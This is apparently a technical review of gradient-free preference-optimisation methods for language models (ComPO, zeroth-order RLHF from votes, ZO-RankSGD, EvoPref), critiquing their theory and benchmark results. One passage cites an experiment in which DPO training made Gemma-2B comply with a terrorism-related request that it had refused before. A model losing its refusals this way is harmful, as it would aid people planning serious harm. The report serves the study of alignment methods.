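Suppose a model has two weights and improves fastest in the direction (3, 1), which the algorithm has to estimate. It tries changing the weights by (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which both improve the model, then by (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which both make it worse. Adding the first two changes and subtracting the others gives (2.8, 0), which is 18 degrees from the true direction. With more random perturbations, the errors on either side of the true direction cancel and the estimate gets closer. But the same changes would have improved or worsened the model if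 the slope had been 100 times steeper, so the algorithm can't determine the steepness from these results and has to choose its step length in some other way.

With millions of weights, the sideways errors take many more comparisons to cancel. For m comparisons and d weights, the useful part of the estimate is about √(2m/(πd)) times as long as the sideways part. The output layer of Mistral-7B has about 131 million weights, so 1,600 comparisons give a ratio of only about 0.003, even if every comparison is correct. Getting within 45 degrees of the gradient would take about 200 million comparisons.

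*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in theory by assuming that only a few weights matter. Specifically, it assumes that the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to at most √s times the gradient's length. A gradient with s equal nonzero entries and zeros everywhere else reaches this limit exactly. The algorithm looks for the sparse direction that agrees best with the comparison results, and the number of comparisons per step grows with s · log(2d/s) instead of d. If 1,000 of the 131 million weights mattered, this would come to about 12,500 comparisons, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

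### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

ComPO (comparison-based preference optimization) is meant to address likelihood displacement, a weakness of DPO. DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and the rejected answer, but the gap can widen even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" and becomes much more likely to say "Yes". They also cite an experiment by Razin and others in which Google's Gemma-2B refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training.

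DPO can make a model less likely to give the preferred answer, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose that raising either weight by 0.1 raises the preferred answer's log-likelihood by 0.1. For the rejected answer, the first weight has twice that effect and the second has the same effect. The quickest way to widen the gap between the two log-likelihoods is to lower the first weight and leave the second unchanged. Lowering the first weight by 0.1 reduces the preferred answer's log-likelihood by 0.1 and the rejected answer's by 0.2, which improves DPO's loss because the gap has grown.

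A better change is to lower the first weight by 0.15 and raise the second by 0.2. This increases the preferred answer's log-likelihood by 0.05 and decreases the rejected answer's by 0.1. ComPO searches for changes like this one.

### How ComPO uses the pairs

ComPO counts a perturbation as a success only if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. It counts every other perturbation as a failure, including those that raise or lower both likelihoods. The algorithm needs no new judgements, because it only computes how likely each perturbed model is to produce two stored answers.

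Chen and colleagues first train the model with DPO, a gradient method, on "clean" pairs, then run ComPO on 100 "noisy" pairs, a kind they think DPO handles badly. They call a pair noisy if the starting model's log-likelihoods for the two answers differ by at most 3, so that one answer is at most about 20 times as likely as the other, and clean otherwise. The preference label on a noisy pair may still be correct.

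For each noisy pair, the program draws 1,600 to 1,800 perturbations of the output layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. It combines the perturbations according to their successes and failures, scales the result to length 1, and sets every entry below a threshold to zero. This replaces the exact sparse search, which would take too much computation. The step is longer when more perturbations succeed, and the program skips the pair if 20% or fewer succeed.

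The success rule is sensible on average. If a small perturbation raises the likelihood of both answers, the opposite perturbation lowers both. ComPO counts both perturbations as failures, so they cancel. The average then points halfway between the direction that raises the preferred answer's likelihood fastest and the one that lowers the rejected answer's likelihood fastest. Backpropagation could compute this direction exactly, and for the output layer it wouldn't have to pass through the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues don't test this alternative, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the benefit comes from gradient-free search or from a better rule for combining the two answers.

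The 20% cut-off may also exclude some of the pairs most prone to displacement. For small perturbations, the expected share of successes is the angle between the two answers' gradients divided by 360 degrees. In the two-weight example, the angle is 18 degrees, so only 5% of perturbations would succeed and ComPO would skip the pair. In general, the cut-off excludes pairs whose gradients are less than 72 degrees apart, and displacement is most likely when the gradients are close together. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, lists the average number of successes for ten noisy pairs. Assuming the standard 1,600 perturbations per pair, the shares range from 15% to 37%, and three pairs fall below the cut-off.

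#### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the exact version of ComPO reaches a point where the gradient of a hidden objective is close to zero. They assume that this objective is smooth, has sparse gradients and improves exactly when ComPO's rule indicates a success.

The last condition can't hold if a model's two likelihoods can move independently. Suppose a model has three versions, A, B and C. Moving from A to B raises both log-likelihoods by 1. Moving from A to C raises the preferred answer's log-likelihood by 2 and the rejected answer's by 0.5. Neither move counts as a success under the rule, in either direction, so all three versions would have to be equally good. But moving from B to C raises the preferred answer's likelihood and lowers the rejected answer's, so C would also have to be better than B. The theorem is therefore at most a rough guide to ComPO.

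The updates also show little sign of sparsity. For Mistral-7B, the threshold keeps 1.18% of the output layer's entries, and it would keep about 1.2% of a pure-noise vector of the same length. The threshold is therefore probably selecting entries where the noise happened to be large, not a small set of important weights.

### Results on chat benchmarks

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs based on AI feedback. In the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for answer length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

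Length-controlled win rate, in %:

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clean pairs only | DPO on clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 16.5 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 24.1 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

ComPO improved all four models by 1.1 to 2.9 points over DPO on the clean pairs, but the ComPO figures are the best of five runs, according to the 2025 paper. The extended version repeats the figures without this note, though it gives an average of 25.0% for Mistral-7B Instruct, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Using that average reduces ComPO's lead over DPO on all pairs from 2.0 points to 0.9 for this model.

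Results on two other benchmarks are mixed. On Arena-Hard, which does not adjust for length, Mistral-7B Instruct scored 14.4% with DPO and 10.5% with ComPO added. Chen and colleagues suggest that shorter answers explain the drop. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO scored 10.4% and ComPO averaged 10.8%, so the result also depends on the judge. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the same model rose from 5.9 to 7.7, while the other three models changed by about 0.2 or less. A gain this large from editing about 1% of one layer is surprising, and a difference in the evaluation set-up could also explain it.

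ComPO also raised the length-controlled win rates of three models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The gains were between 0.8 and 2.1 points.

#### Which parts of the method help

On Mistral-7B Instruct, the average length-controlled win rate rose from 24.7% with 800 perturbations per pair to 26.5% with 5,400. This suggests that the comparisons help, although the difference is only about twice the standard deviation between runs.

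The threshold also matters. In runs with 3,300 perturbations, the win rate averaged 25.9% when the program kept 1% of the entries and 23.4%, below DPO alone, when it kept them all. But removing small entries also shortens the step, to about a third of its length if the entries follow a normal distribution. A run with shorter steps and no threshold would show whether the improvement comes from removing the entries or from shortening the step.

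The extended version adds a safeguard against drift. During training, the model writes answers to other prompts, and the program compares their log-likelihoods under the current and starting models. If the model has drifted too far, the program shortens the next step. The program also revisits some pairs on which enough perturbations succeeded. With both additions, the length-controlled win rate of Gemma-3-4B rose from 40.0% to 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for DPO alone. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B also improved. Nobody rates the answers the model writes, so all the preference information still comes from the stored pairs.

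The evidence on likelihood displacement itself is thin. Chen and colleagues list the log-likelihoods of one preferred and one rejected answer for each of two models. In one run on Llama-3-8B Instruct, the preferred answer became about 3% more likely and the rejected one 10% less likely. In the 2025 paper, they describe the results for Mistral-7B as mixed. They don't check in either version whether ComPO preserves refusals that DPO would have weakened.

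ComPO saves memory but is not especially fast. It needed about 23 gigabytes per GPU for Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 for DPO on different hardware. For Mistral-7B, 600 perturbations took 50 seconds on 30 GPUs. At that rate, 1,600 perturbations for each of 100 pairs would take almost four hours, or about 110 GPU-hours.

These experiments do not include GRPO, so they do not show how gradient-free training compares with it. They also test ComPO only on models already trained with DPO or SimPO, so the results support using it to supplement gradient training, not to replace it.

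### Asking people to compare the models

More fundamentally, stored pairs measure how likely a model is to produce existing texts, not the quality of what it would write. In the Llama example, the preferred answer's log-likelihood was −46.8, or a probability of about 5 in a sextillion (10²¹), so the model would practically never write that answer word for word. Making it 3% more likely is useful only if better answers in general also become more likely, and someone has to read new answers from the model to check that.

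Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, propose asking people to compare new answers during training. Their method perturbs the current model in a random direction v, has both models respond to the same situations, and asks a panel to vote on each pair of responses. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the votes into a reward difference, without a reward model:

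difference = log(share preferring the perturbed model / share preferring the current one).

For example, if the perturbed model wins 73%, 60% and 50% of the votes on three pairs, the differences are about 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and their average is 0.47. The method estimates the gradient by multiplying this average by v and by d/μ, where μ is the size of the perturbation. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so the method limits how close a share can get to 0% or 100%.

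This method resembles MeZO but uses votes instead of a measured loss. Zhang and Ying also describe a version that perturbs only some of the weights at a time.

#### How many votes it takes

Zhang and Ying prove that their method approaches a point where the average reward has almost no slope, though not necessarily the best possible model. They assume that the reward changes smoothly with the weights and that the formula linking rewards to votes is known. If T is the number of updates, N the number of response pairs per update, M the number of votes per pair and H the number of steps in an episode, the expected squared slope is at most a constant times

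Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

The first term comes from searching in random directions, the second from estimating preferences with a limited number of votes, and the third from judging a model by a limited number of responses. Guaranteeing a total below ε requires a number of votes proportional to d⁸H³/ε⁵, times a logarithm. Even for the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO, d⁸ is about 816 million. For the 1,792 parameters that ESSA searches in Qwen2.5-7B, it is about 10²⁶. These figures leave out constants and describe a worst case, so the method might need far fewer votes in practice, but the guarantee is not useful for planning a language-model run.

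The experiments used simulated voters and a small grid world instead of a language model. An agent moved for 20 steps on a grid of 25 squares, collecting rewards and penalties, and each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way. Each update used 1,000 pairs of episodes with 1,000 votes per pair, for a total of a million votes. The method's final average return was 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model, 1.71 for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons, and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. In a related experiment with a panel of only 100 voters, the method still beat these baselines, but its performance fluctuated more during training.

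The advantage over DPO may not extend to language models. DPO's derivation assumes that an action always has the same result. This assumption fails in the grid, where moves are unreliable, but holds for language models, because the token a model chooses always appears next.

Real votes would also provide little information about small changes to a model. If a perturbed model's answers are better by 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, people prefer them only 52.5% of the time. Correct votes then outnumber wrong ones by 5 in 100, so matching the accuracy of error-free comparisons takes about 400 times as many votes. At that rate, a run with 15,000 perturbed models, like Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs, would need about 6 million votes. Stored pairs avoid the need for so many votes because each judgement can be reused for any number of perturbed models.

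Larger perturbations make differences easier to see but make the estimate of the local slope less accurate. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) recommends using the smallest perturbation whose effect people can still notice. Zhang and Ying's proof also needs moderately sized perturbations, because dividing by a very small μ would magnify errors in the votes.

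#### Rankings instead of pairs

Tang and colleagues reduce the number of requests by having people rank several perturbed versions at once. Their method, ZO-RankSGD, turns a ranking into pairwise comparisons and averages the difference between the better and worse perturbation in each pair. A full ranking of five versions gives ten comparisons.

These comparisons overlap, so they contain less information than ten separate ones. In tests on simple mathematical functions, fully ranking 10 versions worked better than picking the best of 100, even though a full ranking of 10 gives 45 comparisons and picking the best of 100 gives 99. On simulated robots, ZO-RankSGD did about as well as a similar method that used the actual rewards, which suggests that rankings lose little useful information when they are correct.

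The theory assumes error-free rankings, though the researchers report that the method also tolerated some mistakes in simulations. In their test with human judgement, they ranked images themselves, knowing what the experiment was for. The method adjusted only the random input to an image generator and left the generator's weights unchanged, so the search was much smaller than in training a language model.

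### EvoPref: automatic scores and a population of models

Having other models score the answers also avoids the cost of human votes. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this with a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B Instruct. Each adapter gets a separate helpfulness score from a reward model and a harmlessness score from the safety classifier Llama Guard, while its accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, serves as the honesty score.

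EvoPref selects adapters that do well, adds random noise to them, and sometimes mixes two adapters' matrices, whereas ES averages perturbations into one update. An adapter ranks above another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Among adapters of equal rank, EvoPref favours those whose scores differ most from the others'. It also keeps an archive that divides the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and stores at most one adapter in each. After 50 rounds, the archive holds 187 adapters on average, some more helpful and others more cautious.

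The baselines were DPO and three related gradient methods (IPO, KTO and ORPO), plus CMA-ES, random search and two other multi-objective evolutionary methods, but not GRPO. Each method had 48 GPU-hours per run, and Guo and colleagues report medians over 30 runs.

| Measure | DPO | ORPO | CMA-ES | EvoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference coverage, % | 67.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| Answers that follow a near-identical template, % | 23.3 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 11.0 |
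| RewardBench accuracy, % | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| TruthfulQA, % | 51.8 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Safe answers to adversarial prompts, % | 89.2 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

Preference coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method's accuracy exceeds 60%. EvoPref has a large lead, but it produces more than 100 models per run, whereas each gradient baseline produces one. If a group counts as covered when any adapter in the archive handles it well, EvoPref has many more chances to cover it. Without the archive, EvoPref's coverage fell to 71.2%, close to ORPO's 70.0%. This is consistent with much of the advantage coming from keeping many models.

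The quality scores also favour EvoPref because its search overlaps with the final test. Llama Guard scores safety in both, and the 100 TruthfulQA questions used in the search are among the 817 in the test. The gradient methods trained on human preference pairs from HH-RLHF, whereas EvoPref took only prompts from that collection and optimised its three automatic scores. Its small leads in safety and truthfulness could therefore come from the training signal rather than from evolution. On RewardBench, which is more independent of that signal, EvoPref leads ORPO by only half a point.

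Guo and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores are imperfect and that they did not ask people to judge the answers. A fairer test would use a gradient method to train a similar number of adapters with different priorities on the same three scores. People could then compare answers from the two collections without knowing which method produced each one.
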